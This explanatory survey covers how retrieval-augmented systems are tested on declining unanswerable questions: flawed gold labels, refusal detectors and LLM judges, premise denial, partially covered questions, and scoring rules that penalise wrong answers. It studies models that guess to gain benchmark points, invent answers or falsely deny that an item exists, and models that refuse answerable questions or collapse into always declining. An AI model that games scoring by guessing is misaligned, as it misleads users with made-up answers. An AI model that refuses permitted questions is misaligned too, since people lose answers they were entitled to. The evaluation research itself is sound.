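### When the label is wrong

In tests of whole systems, each system retrieves its own documents, and checking them all by hand for an answer is impractical. Some researchers instead use gold documents, which a dataset's makers have marked as relevant to each question. If a system retrieves none of the gold documents for a question, the researchers label that question unanswerable for that system and expect it to refuse.

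A question can be labeled unanswerable when none of the retrieved documents is on a list of documents known to answer it. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) found that this shortcut fails as search improves. One question in its data asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. A retrieved document explained that the meters rely on an enzyme that reacts only with D-glucose. This document answers the question but was not on the list, so a system that used it would be marked wrong and one that declined would be marked right.

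Researchers ran four search methods on 858 conversation turns from RECOR, a dataset of multi-turn questions, and had the language model phi-4 judge whether the five retrieved documents supported the reference answer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited 250 of these document sets without seeing the original labels. Precision in the table is the share of "unanswerable" labels that were correct, excluding cases where the documents contained part of the answer.

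| Search method | Ranking quality (0 to 1) | Turns with no gold document (%) | Of those, turns whose documents held the answer (%) | Precision by phi-4 | Precision by the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, current turn only | 0.18 | 72 | 28 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Keywords, with earlier conversation | 0.44 | 35 | 45 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Keywords, three expanded queries | 0.55 | 23 | 68 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
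| The same plus search by meaning | 0.59 | 18 | 72 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

A flawless system would answer exactly when its documents contain the answer. If phi-4's judgments are right, the shortcut would give that system a negative rejection rate of at most 72% with the weakest search and at most 28% with the strongest. Better search would therefore make the system look worse at declining, even though it still declined whenever it should.

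Much of the fall in precision occurs because stronger methods leave the model without the answer less often. By phi-4's count, this happened on 386 turns with the weakest method and 42 with the strongest, so gaps in the list of gold documents account for a growing share of the apparent misses. Many of the uncredited answers came from documents close to the gold ones. For the third method in the table, 41% were in documents that RECOR had collected as near-misses for the same question and presumed to lack the answer.

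Answers from Qwen3-4B, a small model, suggest that phi-4 was identifying documents that contained the answer, not just documents on the right topic. When Qwen3-4B answered from the disputed documents under the first three methods, it was correct on 62 to 67% of the turns where phi-4 had found the answer and 23 to 30% of those where phi-4 had found none. The exact rates are uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately on individual cases, but all seven ways of labelling showed the same decline. Precision also fell from 0.72 to 0.50 on MTRAG, where human annotators had chosen the relevant passages. Of 258 comparisons that a study of such systems might report, 75 changed direction or statistical significance when Kochergin and Konovalov replaced the shortcut with phi-4's labels.

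Incomplete searching has affected other datasets too. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) re-examined 800 questions in six languages that two datasets marked as unanswerable. Some had answers on the web, but the datasets' makers had retrieved the wrong article. According to Kochergin and Konovalov, these cases make up 50 to 74% of the questions annotated as unanswerable in TyDi QA, one of the two datasets.

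Questions labeled answerable can also turn out to be unanswerable. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed yes-or-no questions that already had a recorded answer and found 9% of those from TyDi QA and 13% of those from another set unanswerable. One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage never mentioned Australia. A system that correctly declined to answer it would be marked as making a false refusal.

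### Empty passages

A test with correct labels can still be too easy. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 97 unanswerable questions in one part of that competition came with no passages. A program could therefore get a perfect score on them by returning "I don't know" whenever the passage field was blank, without reading the question.

Language models decline nearly as easily when they have no documents. In Kochergin and Konovalov's experiments, Qwen3-4B declined 99% of the turns in this condition. But a high rate without documents does not measure how often a system declines when its passages are on the right subject but do not contain the answer. Bondarenko and colleagues recommend adding irrelevant passages to the unanswerable questions.

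### Checks that make a label credible

The most important check is a search of the whole collection for the answer. Checking every passage against every question is rarely practical, even with a model. For DeclineCraft's 300 unanswerable questions and 11,612 passages, it would take about 3.5 million judgments. Researchers instead check the top of a ranked list. Peng and colleagues checked six passages, and Liu and colleagues checked ten. Thakur and colleagues also had a model read ten passages, but they searched once with the question and once with the missing fact. Searching with the fact helps because a passage can state the answer in terms that hardly resemble the question. Thakur and colleagues then reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand against the wiki. They dropped 21 malformed ones, such as questions about steel, which the game doesn't have, and found none with an answer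 in the collection.

When systems retrieve their own documents, the researcher also has to check whether each retrieved set contains the answer. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend using judge models from more than one family and first testing them on documents from an unrelated conversation, where the answer should hardly ever appear. Phi-4 marked the answer as present in 4.1% of those cases, and one of the smaller judges did so in 30.7%.

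Asking the questions without any documents tests whether a model can answer them from memory. Thakur and colleagues ran this check on their 300 unanswerable questions, and Setiawan included a similar condition. If memory counts as a source, a correct answer means the "unanswerable" label is wrong for that model. If only the documents count, the label stands, but the result shows that some failures to decline may be correct answers from memory. A model told to decline when it has no documents will do so even when it could answer from memory. Qwen3-4B answered only 1% of the disputed RECOR questions correctly without documents, and Kochergin and Konovalov rightly don't treat that as evidence that it couldn't answer the rest. Researchers also have to repeat the check for each new model.

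Finally, the answerable and unanswerable questions should be similar in style, or a model could learn to decline based on how a question is worded. Thakur and colleagues produced both kinds by the same procedure and removed questions containing words such as "new" or "recently". They also tried three models as question writers and kept the one whose two kinds of question were hardest to tell apart by wording. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) describes a looser match. Its 1,032 unanswerable questions came from sites such as Quora, and software searched three existing datasets for the answerable questions closest to them in meaning. Forum and dataset questions can share a topic but still differ in style. Setiawan avoided this problem by using the same question with and without its supporting passage.

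## How a response is judged to be a refusal

Even a test with perfect labels needs a rule for deciding which replies count as refusals. The rule matters little when a reply plainly declines or plainly answers, but models also decline and then guess, answer with a warning, or deny that the thing in the question exists. A system's measured refusal rate can double or halve depending on how researchers count these replies.

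### Fixed sentences, phrase lists and LLM judges

The simplest detector is a text search for a fixed refusal sentence, like the one Chen and colleagues used. It takes little computation and always gives the same result, but it misses any refusal worded differently, which is why their judge found nearly twice as many refusals in ChatGPT's English replies as the search did. A text search can also count replies that are not refusals. Thakur and colleagues told models to begin a refusal with "The provided context does not contain the answer", and some replies gave that sentence and then declared that the item did not exist.

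A phrase list counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of many set phrases, such as "I don't know", "cannot answer" or "not mentioned". It misses refusals with unusual wording ("none of these pages gets into that") and wrongly counts answers that use a listed phrase for another purpose ("the price is not mentioned, but the armor gives 8 points"). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a phrase list with WildGuard, a trained classifier, on replies to 450 prompts from XSTest, a test of safety refusals. The phrase list agreed with the human labels 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard 96.3%. The comparison left out replies on which the human annotators disagreed, so both figures describe the easier cases. Refusals for lack of information may also vary more in wording than safety refusals do.

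The third detector is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the reply and a rubric (written instructions on what counts as a refusal) and returns a label. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the logs of businesses in China, also shows the judge the documents. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the reference answers and the test's label for whether the model should have declined. Its prompt notes that these can be noisy, but seeing the expected behaviour may still bias the judge toward reporting it.

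A language model used as a judge can recognize a refusal in any wording, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a text search's. Kirichenko and colleagues labeled 300 replies by hand, using half to develop their judge and half to test it. Llama 3.1 8B missed 17% of the refusals, and 14% of the replies it labeled as refusals were not refusals. GPT-4o missed 23%, but only 4% of its refusal labels were wrong. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 88% and 89%, and the researchers chose Llama because it was cheaper and missed fewer refusals.

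### Five replies to one question

The rules disagree on some replies to the question about copper horse armor. The correct answer is 4 armor points, but it isn't in the collection or, as far as the researchers could tell, in the models' training data. In the table, the first, fourth and fifth replies are shortened from real replies by Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, respectively. Llama gave this answer without documents but declined when it had them. The second and third replies are made up for illustration. The last column applies the rubric of Kirichenko and colleagues, who count any reply that expresses enough uncertainty or challenges the question as a refusal.

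| Reply | Fixed sentence | Thakur, strict | Thakur, lenient | Kirichenko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal: "The provided context does not contain the answer." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Refusal and guess: the same sentence, then "It is most likely 5 points." | yes | no | no | yes |
| Hedged answer: "Probably 5 points, but I am not certain." | no | no | no | yes |
| Premise denial: "That is not a recognized item, so it provides 0 points." | no | no | yes | probably |
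| Unsupported answer: "It provides 8 points." | no | no | no | no |
| Rate over the five replies | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The same five replies can give a refusal rate of 20% or 80%, depending on how refusals are judged. Checking for the fixed sentence and applying the lenient rule both give 40%, but they count different replies as refusals, so equal rates may not describe the same behaviour. Miao and colleagues' rubric would give 20%, because it doesn't count a reply as a refusal if it attempts a guess or contains a wrong or invented answer.

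Either treatment of the two guesses is reasonable. A person who reads "most likely 5 points" after the model admits that the documents don't contain the answer knows not to trust the number much, and may prefer it to no answer. A program that extracts the number from the reply loses the warning. Kirichenko and colleagues also cover questions that are ambiguous or a matter of opinion, where a qualified answer is often best, so their broad rule suits their test. The rule is too broad for negative rejection, because a model could pass by adding "I may be wrong" to every invented figure.

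### Premise denial

A premise denial is a reply that asserts, without support, that something named in the question does not exist. It sounds like a refusal, and both often start from the observation that the passages do not mention the item. The model can check that observation by reading the few passages it was given, but whether the item exists depends on the state of the world when the question is asked.

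A lack of any mention in the documents shows that something does not exist only if the documents would have mentioned it. A complete staff register can show that a company employs nobody called Smith, but a copy of a wiki from March 2025 cannot show that Minecraft has no copper horse armor, because the developers kept adding items. Thakur and colleagues therefore count a denial as a failure even when it is true, since the documents gave the model no way to establish it. Their judge accepts as a refusal a reply saying that it would need information on whether the armor exists. It classes "not part of vanilla Minecraft" as a denial, even if the reply first said that the context lacks the answer.

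The practical reason for not counting a denial as a refusal is that it gives the user false information, often more than one piece of it. After its denial, Qwen3 32B also gave a value of 0 and suggested that the user might have meant golden horse armor. If denials counted as refusals, a system that denied the existence of everything missing from its documents would score 100% on questions like this one, while telling users that none of the game's recent additions exist.

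There is also a case for the lenient count. Some questions have false premises, like the one about the opinions of the non-existent Judge Wilgarten, and a denial is the best reply to them. A model with no reason to think its sources are out of date may have difficulty telling a false premise from a question about something newer than those sources. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt did not mention that the game might contain newer items. The three annotators in that study also agreed less when they had to separate denials from refusals than when the two were merged (0.57 against 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement explained below).

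The choice between the strict and lenient counts had a large effect on the results. With one round of retrieval, the average rate was 56.4% on the strict count and 70.2% on the lenient one. Without documents, the rates were 17.1% and 49.5%. The difference was small for the Command A model, at 69.7% strict and 72.0% lenient, but large for the Qwen3.5 family, at 35.1% and 73.9%. By the lenient count the two are about equally good at declining, although Command A produces admissions of ignorance twice as often. The choice can also reverse a finding. When 13 models answered without documents, letting them reason at length first lowered their strict rate by 14 percentage points on average but raised their lenient rate by 1.9.

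For a collection that can go out of date, the strict count, which excludes denials, is the better main figure. The lenient count, which includes them, makes sense where the documents are a complete record, but a denial that then gives a value for a different item should still not count as a refusal. Reporting the share of denials separately lets readers apply either rule.

### Questions that the sources answer in part

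A single label also fails when the documents cover only part of a question. Suppose a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is needed and whether a 70% average is enough, but the assistant's material covers only the first two. The assistant should answer the first two parts and decline the third. That reply would count as a refusal under a phrase list, but not under a rule that excludes any reply containing an answer. Neither label shows that the assistant handled all three parts correctly.

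In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored each part of a question separately. He wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software tools, and paired each with six sets of reference material. Three sets covered one part each, two covered two parts, and one covered everything. This gave 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. He also tried to make the partial sets suggest answers they did not contain. One set included the facts that a visa applicant pays the health surcharge and that dependants have the same entitlement as the applicant, but not what the payment buys, so a model might answer that healthcare is free for the whole family.

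Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each case five times under each of two prompts. The default prompt only supplied the material. The other also told the model to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover part of the question. A judge labeled every part. An uncovered part passed if the reply made no claim about it, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" failed. Replies could pass by ignoring the part or by admitting the gap, which makes the measure a little more generous than a refusal rate. A covered part failed if the reply left it unanswered, added an unsupported claim (even a true one) or overstated the material, for instance by changing "may" to "will".

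Mohammadi first used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 score the same replies. All figures are percentages and exclude the few parts that a model refused on safety or policy grounds.

| Model and prompt | Uncovered parts with a claim: Haiku judge | Same: Sonnet judge | Covered parts with an added claim: Haiku judge | Same: Sonnet judge | All parts handled correctly: Haiku judge | Same: Sonnet judge |
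|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 71 | 85 | 25 | 56 | 54 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 90 | 93 | 26 | 41 | 44 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 99 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 6 | 9 | 8 | 19 | 87 | 81 |

According to the Haiku judge's labels, the models left only 29% and 10% of the uncovered parts unanswered by default, and 100% and 94% with the instruction. The instruction also led Llama to leave 7% of the covered parts unanswered. Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, when the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, a reply might give an unqualified "no".

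Changing the judge had little effect on the instructed models' scores for uncovered parts but a large effect on the scores for added claims. It also changed how Claude Haiku 4.5 compared with Llama. Under the default prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 10 percentage points higher than Llama on parts handled correctly when Haiku was the judge (95% interval: 1 to 19 points higher). When Sonnet was the judge, it scored 2 points lower (95% interval: 11 points lower to 8 higher), which is no clear difference. The Haiku judge may have favoured replies from its own model. But it was also lenient toward Llama, and Mohammadi says his data can't separate favouritism from differences in how the two models write.

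One person ran this pilot, with 30 cases and two models, and both judges come from the same family. The instruction's effect is large enough that it is hard to explain by chance, but the comparison between the models is fragile.

Mohammadi also tried an existing faithfulness metric, RAGAS, on 20 replies from an earlier version of the test. None received a perfect score, not even the five he had found free of unsupported claims. RAGAS lowers the score for every statement the documents don't support, including statements like "I don't have that information". A faithfulness score can therefore penalise a system for declining correctly.

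Documents can also be partial because they are too general. *CLADE* (2026) reports tests with pages that give only the answer's broader category, as if a question asked which species a bird eats and the page mentioned only "beetles". In a check on 120 questions, no model gave the exact answer from such a page, but 17.5% to 45.0% of replies, depending on the model, gave the category. Such a reply is supported by the page but doesn't answer the question. A rubric needs to specify how to count it, because it is neither a refusal nor an unsupported answer.

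### Checking a judge against people

The usual way to validate a judge is to have people label a sample of replies and see how often the judge agrees. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is common. If a system declines only 10% of the questions, a judge that labels every reply an answer will agree with people 90% of the time without detecting a single refusal. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

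*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

The useless judge has an observed agreement of 0.9 and an expected agreement of 0.9, so its kappa is 0, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks and found that raw agreement exceeded agreement corrected for chance by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. Some judges also moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a good record on another task is weak evidence that a judge can recognise refusals.

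The human labels should therefore cover refusals in particular. Miao and colleagues report that the kappa between their judge and the human labels averaged 0.77 over three tasks but was 0.71 on refusals, with 87% raw agreement on 50 replies. Two experts labeling refusals independently reached a kappa of 0.87. These figures should be read with some caution, because the same results include a kappa of 0.93 with 91% raw agreement for recognising contradictions, and kappa cannot exceed raw agreement.

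Miao and colleagues also had three judges score the same systems, and the rejection rates nearly matched. For Gemini 2.5 Pro they were 33.6%, 35.8% and 34.5%. The rate therefore doesn't depend much on which of the three applies the rubric, but it could still be wrong, since judges following the same rubric can make the same mistakes.

Automated judges do better when the distinction is clear. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether software agents refrain from acting when they should. Three annotators labeled 200 replies and agreed unanimously on 91.5% of them. The judge differed from the majority on four, each time labeling a reply a refusal when most annotators had not. An earlier version of the judge had failed to recognise partial refusals, in which an agent blocks the problematic step and completes the safe ones, until the researchers added them to the rubric. Judging the quality of a refusal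 is harder. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a judge decided whether a model had properly explained why a question was unanswerable. It matched the human consensus 86% of the time and often rejected explanations that people found useful.

Mohammadi's own checks show that agreement with the judge depends on the rubric, so a kappa measured before a rubric change can't be assumed to hold afterwards. In the first round he labeled 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 28, a kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements involved an answer with an extra claim attached, so he added a verdict for that case. In the next round, on new replies, agreement fell to 18 of 30 and kappa to 0.45. Five of the twelve disagreements were his own mistakes. After he clarified the rules, kappa was 0.52 with the Haiku judge and 0.61 with the Sonnet judge.

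A random sample may contain too few borderline replies to test a judge properly. If 5% of replies are borderline, a random sample of 200 will include about ten. Thakur and colleagues instead drew equal numbers of replies that their judge had labeled as refusals, denials and answers. The judge matched the majority human label on 96% of these, and most disagreements concerned replies that combined the refusal sentence with a denial. Only nine of the 70 replies were of this kind. Even 30 would leave a lot of uncertainty, since a judge that gets 24 of 30 right could have a true accuracy from about 63% to 90%. However, overall agreement on a sample chosen this way doesn't describe agreement on the full set of replies.

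A validated judge's error rates also make it possible to estimate how far the published rate is off. If *r* is the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the judge detects and *f* the share of other replies that it mistakes for refusals, then

*measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f*

Of the judges that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled 83% of refusals and GPT-4o labeled 77%. The published figures imply that they also mislabeled about 9% and 2% of other replies as refusals. A system that truly declined 90% of the questions would therefore score about 76% with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and 70% with GPT-4o. The real error rates may be lower, because the researchers chose their sample to include many replies that an early version of the judge had probably mislabeled.

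## Scoring refusal together with answer correctness

A negative rejection rate means little on its own, because a system that declines every question scores 100%. One test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) has this weakness. The researchers gave models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, without any supporting text. They counted a reply as correct if it began with the word "ABSTAIN", so a program that printed only that word would have scored 100%.

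Adding answerable questions helps, but a combined score can still hide needless refusals. A 50-item test by the same researchers counted both correct answers and correct refusals toward a single accuracy score. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored between 96% and 98% and declined every unanswerable item, but also refused 10% of the answerable ones.

### The outcomes and the rates

A system can answer an answerable question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline it. It can decline an unanswerable question or answer it, and here any such answer counts as wrong. Three rates describe the refusals:

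*false refusal rate = answerable questions declined ÷ all answerable questions*

*refusal precision = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all questions declined*

*refusal recall = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all unanswerable questions*

Refusal recall is another name for the negative rejection rate. Refusal F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), an average that stays close to the lower of the two.

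Suppose two systems, A and B, each receive 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct answer | 80 | 65 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 15 | 5 |
| Answerable, declined | 5 | 30 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 50 | 95 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 50 | 5 |
| Negative rejection rate | 50% | 95% |
| False refusal rate | 5% | 30% |
| Refusal precision | 0.91 | 0.76 |
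| Refusal F1 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

B has a clearly better refusal F1 than A but gives 15 fewer correct answers. Refusal F1 doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so A's score would still be 0.65 if all 80 of its correct answers had been wrong.

### How the cost and the mix decide the ranking

The scoring rule from the discussion of when to decline does count correctness. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c*. On this test, A gives 80 correct answers and 65 wrong ones, so it scores 80 − 65*c*. B gives 65 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so it scores 65 − 10*c*. B scores higher when 55*c* > 15, or when *c* is above about 0.27. B is therefore the better system if a wrong answer does at least a third as much harm as a correct one does good.

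This result depends on half the questions being unanswerable. An even split is convenient for a test, but users of a well-stocked collection may ask far fewer questions that it can't answer. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, B overtakes A at

*c = 0.15(1 − u) ÷ (0.10 + 0.35u)*

| Share of unanswerable questions | Cost of a wrong answer at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 |
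| 20% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.21 |
| 0% | 1.50 |

B's advantage comes mostly from unanswerable questions, where it avoids 45 wrong answers per 100. On answerable questions, it avoids only 10 wrong answers per 100 and loses 15 correct ones. With *c* = 1, A is therefore the better choice if users rarely ask unanswerable questions, and B is better if the collection has many gaps. Above *c* = 1.5, B is better for any mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

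Refusal F1 also changes with the mix of questions. With 1,900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, B wrongly declines 570 answerable questions and correctly declines 95 unanswerable ones. Its refusal F1 falls to 0.25 while A's falls to 0.41, so A now leads, although neither system has changed its behaviour on either kind of question. Because the ranking depends on the mix and the cost *c*, a published score is useful to other people only if it comes with the counts, so that they can calculate the result for their own mix and cost.

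### The refusal part of Trust-Score

Song and colleagues combine refusal and correctness in a metric called Trust-Score. Its refusal part starts with refusal F1 and adds a matching F1 for the decision to answer. For this answering F1, precision is the share of answered questions that were answerable, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the system answered. The refusal part is the average of the two:

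*F1 for grounded refusals = (refusal F1 + answering F1) ÷ 2*

In the even-split example, A has an answering F1 of 0.78 and B has 0.80, so their averages are 0.71 and 0.82.

A system that declines every question has an answering F1 of 0, and one that answers every question has a refusal F1 of 0, so neither can score above 0.5 on the average of the two. If *u* is the proportion of unanswerable questions, always declining scores *u* ÷ (1 + *u*) and always answering scores (1 − *u*) ÷ (2 − *u*), so declining scores higher when more than half the questions are unanswerable. In ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, 36% were unanswerable. One version of Llama 2 7B declined every question and scored 26.28 out of 100, while another answered every question and scored 39.15. In QAMPARI, whose questions each have many answers, 70.5% were unanswerable. The same two versions again declined everything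 and answered everything, but scored 41.35 and 22.78 respectively.

Trust-Score is the average of this refusal score, a score for answer correctness and a score for citations. To score correctness, Song and colleagues find the share of document-supported reference claims that the system's reply contains for each answerable question it answered. They add up these shares, divide the total once by the number of questions answered and once by the number of answerable questions, and take the F1 of the two results. Answering an unanswerable question increases the number of questions answered but not the total, so it lowers both the correctness score and the refusal score. If each question in the example has one claim, A gets 0.65 for correctness and B gets 0.74.

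Averaging three scores can rank a system higher than one most people would prefer. Song and colleagues showed Llama 3 8B two sample answers before each ASQA question, and it answered only 14 of 948. The citation score covers only answered questions, so the model scored 86.50 for citations, which raised its Trust-Score to 39.36. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, given the same kind of prompt, answered nearly every question and did far better on correctness (50.55 against 3.01), but poor citations held its Trust-Score to 32.99. Trust-Score also has no explicit *c*. Its equal weights implicitly set how much an unsupported answer counts against a system, and users can't easily change that to match their own judgment.

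### Scoring in CRAG

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explicitly penalizes wrong answers relative to refusals. Its Comprehensive RAG Benchmark has 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, film and general subjects. Human graders give 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer (a refusal, an empty reply or a request to clarify the question) and −1 for an incorrect one. A system's "truthfulness" is its average score. In the automatic version, language models grade the answers and give 1 point to both perfect and useful ones, so truthfulness is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

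CRAG gives every refusal a score of 0, so a system that always declines scores 0, and one that guesses badly scores below 0. Justified and needless refusals earn the same score, so CRAG's scores don't yield a negative rejection rate. Many refusals must have been justified, because Yang and colleagues estimate that the top five web pages contained the answer to only about 69% of the questions.

The table shows automatic scores, in percent, for two models told to say "I don't know" when their confidence was low. "With retrieval" means the models received extracts from up to 50 web pages and a database of facts.

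| Model | Correct | Wrong | Missing | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no documents | 33.5 | 13.5 | 53.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with retrieval | 43.6 | 30.1 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, no documents | 32.3 | 28.9 | 38.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, with retrieval | 40.6 | 31.6 | 27.8 | 9.1 |

Retrieval gave GPT-4 Turbo 10 more correct answers per 100 questions but also nearly 17 more wrong ones, which Yang and colleagues attribute to irrelevant search results. Accuracy therefore rises, but truthfulness falls because it uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With any *c* below about 0.61, retrieval would score higher. For Llama 3 70B, it scores higher with any *c* up to about 3. These models date from 2024, so the figures are more useful for understanding the scoring than for judging present systems.

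Yang and colleagues also had people grade five commercial products. ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG had almost the same truthfulness scores, 41.5% and 41.4%, but ChatGPT Plus left 1.9% of questions unanswered and got 25.0% wrong, while Meta SG left 21.8% unanswered and got 16.0% wrong. Most of CRAG's makers work at Meta. If the penalty for a wrong answer had been 2, Meta SG would have led by about 9 points. When Yang and colleagues weighted the question types by how often people ask them, ChatGPT Plus dropped from third place to last, at 41.8%, and Meta SG rose to 50.5%.

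### Risk-coverage curves

All the scores so far describe a system at one level of caution. If it also reports how confident it is in each answer, a researcher can see how it would do at every level. Selective question answering, as Thakur and colleagues describe it, studies when to withhold answers so as to limit the errors among those given. Its two basic quantities are

*coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions*

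*risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered*

To draw the curve, the researcher sorts the answers from most to least confident and moves a cut-off down the list, recording risk and coverage at each step. Suppose a system answers ten questions and its answers, sorted this way, are four right, one wrong, one right, one wrong, one right and two wrong. If it gives only the top four answers, coverage is 40% and risk is 0. With the top six, coverage is 60% and risk is about 17%, and with all ten, risk is 40%. If its confidence were random, the expected risk would be 40% at every level of coverage. The curve therefore depends both on how many answers are right and on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

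A and B are each a single point on such a plot. On the even mix, A has 72.5% coverage and 45% risk, and B has 37.5% coverage and 13% risk. To reach B's point, A would have to withhold 70 of its 145 answers, 55 of them wrong and 15 correct.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports how often Qwen3-8B declined questions, and how accurate its answers were, before and after training with a reward that penalised wrong answers but not expressions of uncertainty. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model rarely declined before training, and 22.3% of its answers were correct. After training, it declined 55.2% of the questions, and 40.2% of the answers it still gave were correct. That is about 18 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with about 10 if it had declined at random, so the model was mostly withholding answers that would have been wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult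 science questions, it declined 27.5% after training, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Despite the improvement, about 60% of the PopQA answers it gave were still wrong, which is too many for anyone to rely on it.

### Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

Ordinary accuracy sets *c* = 0, so by the threshold rule a system gets its best expected score by never declining, however unsure it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this incentive is a main reason models still make things up after training that should have stopped it. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is right about 1 time in 365, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. When asked to give the birthday of one of the paper's authors only if it knew it, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

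Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a made-up claim. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure, and developers who tune models for these rankings will favour guessing. Adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change that if the main tests still reward guessing. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive either, because a guess still scores better than a refusal when the search finds nothing useful.

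Tests made only of unanswerable questions have the opposite fault. The paper's remedy, a stated penalty for mistakes, would correct both faults because it is added to the benchmarks that developers already use. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to choose between building a model like A and one like B without knowing which will score better. If it is stated, a single model can answer freely when the penalty is small and hold back when it is large. Researchers can test whether a model does this by running the same questions under several penalties. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the main claim and now uses the term "open rubric" evaluations for such tests.

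The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* remarks that the central idea of the OpenAI paper is not new, which is largely fair. CRAG already penalised wrong answers in 2024, and the paper itself points to school examinations that deduct marks for them. Its own proposals are to state the penalty openly and to change the mainstream benchmarks instead of adding new ones.

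A more serious doubt is how strongly benchmark scores shape a model, since the proof only describes the best strategy for a test-taker who wants points. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations and says only that most of them encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees about the benchmarks but adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that developers train models on those preferences. If so, changing how every benchmark is scored would leave part of the incentive to guess in place.

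Even with the right incentive, a system may not learn to decline when it should. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded success with 1, an error with 0 and a safe fallback, such as declining, with a value *r* in between. This is the same incentive as a stated penalty, because subtracting *r* from every reward and dividing by 1 − *r* gives 1 for success, 0 for the fallback and −*r* ÷ (1 − *r*) for an error. On a maze task, a standard training method with *r* = 0.1 drove use of the fallback toward zero, while at every tested value from 0.3 up the system soon took the fallback every time. Arora and colleagues explain that a system that nearly always falls back makes very few attempts, so it gets almost no training signal that could bring it back to trying. Developers therefore can't simply copy a test's scoring rule into training and expect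 well-judged refusals, though this result doesn't show that stated penalties make bad tests.

Other training results are more encouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the view that grading affects how models behave, at least when the grade is used in training.

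*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also lists limits of its own approach. Scoring replies as correct, wrong or "I don't know" treats all errors as equally bad and has no category for hedged answers or questions back to the user. A joint score for negative rejection is therefore subject to all the earlier disputes over what counts as a refusal.

### Telling a trade-off from an improvement

A system's negative rejection rate may rise because the system has become better at recognising missing information, or only because it has become more cautious. Raising the confidence threshold of a fixed system removes answers to both answerable and unanswerable questions, so neither the negative rejection rate nor the false refusal rate can fall. The change can still be worth making if *c* is high, but it doesn't make the system any better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

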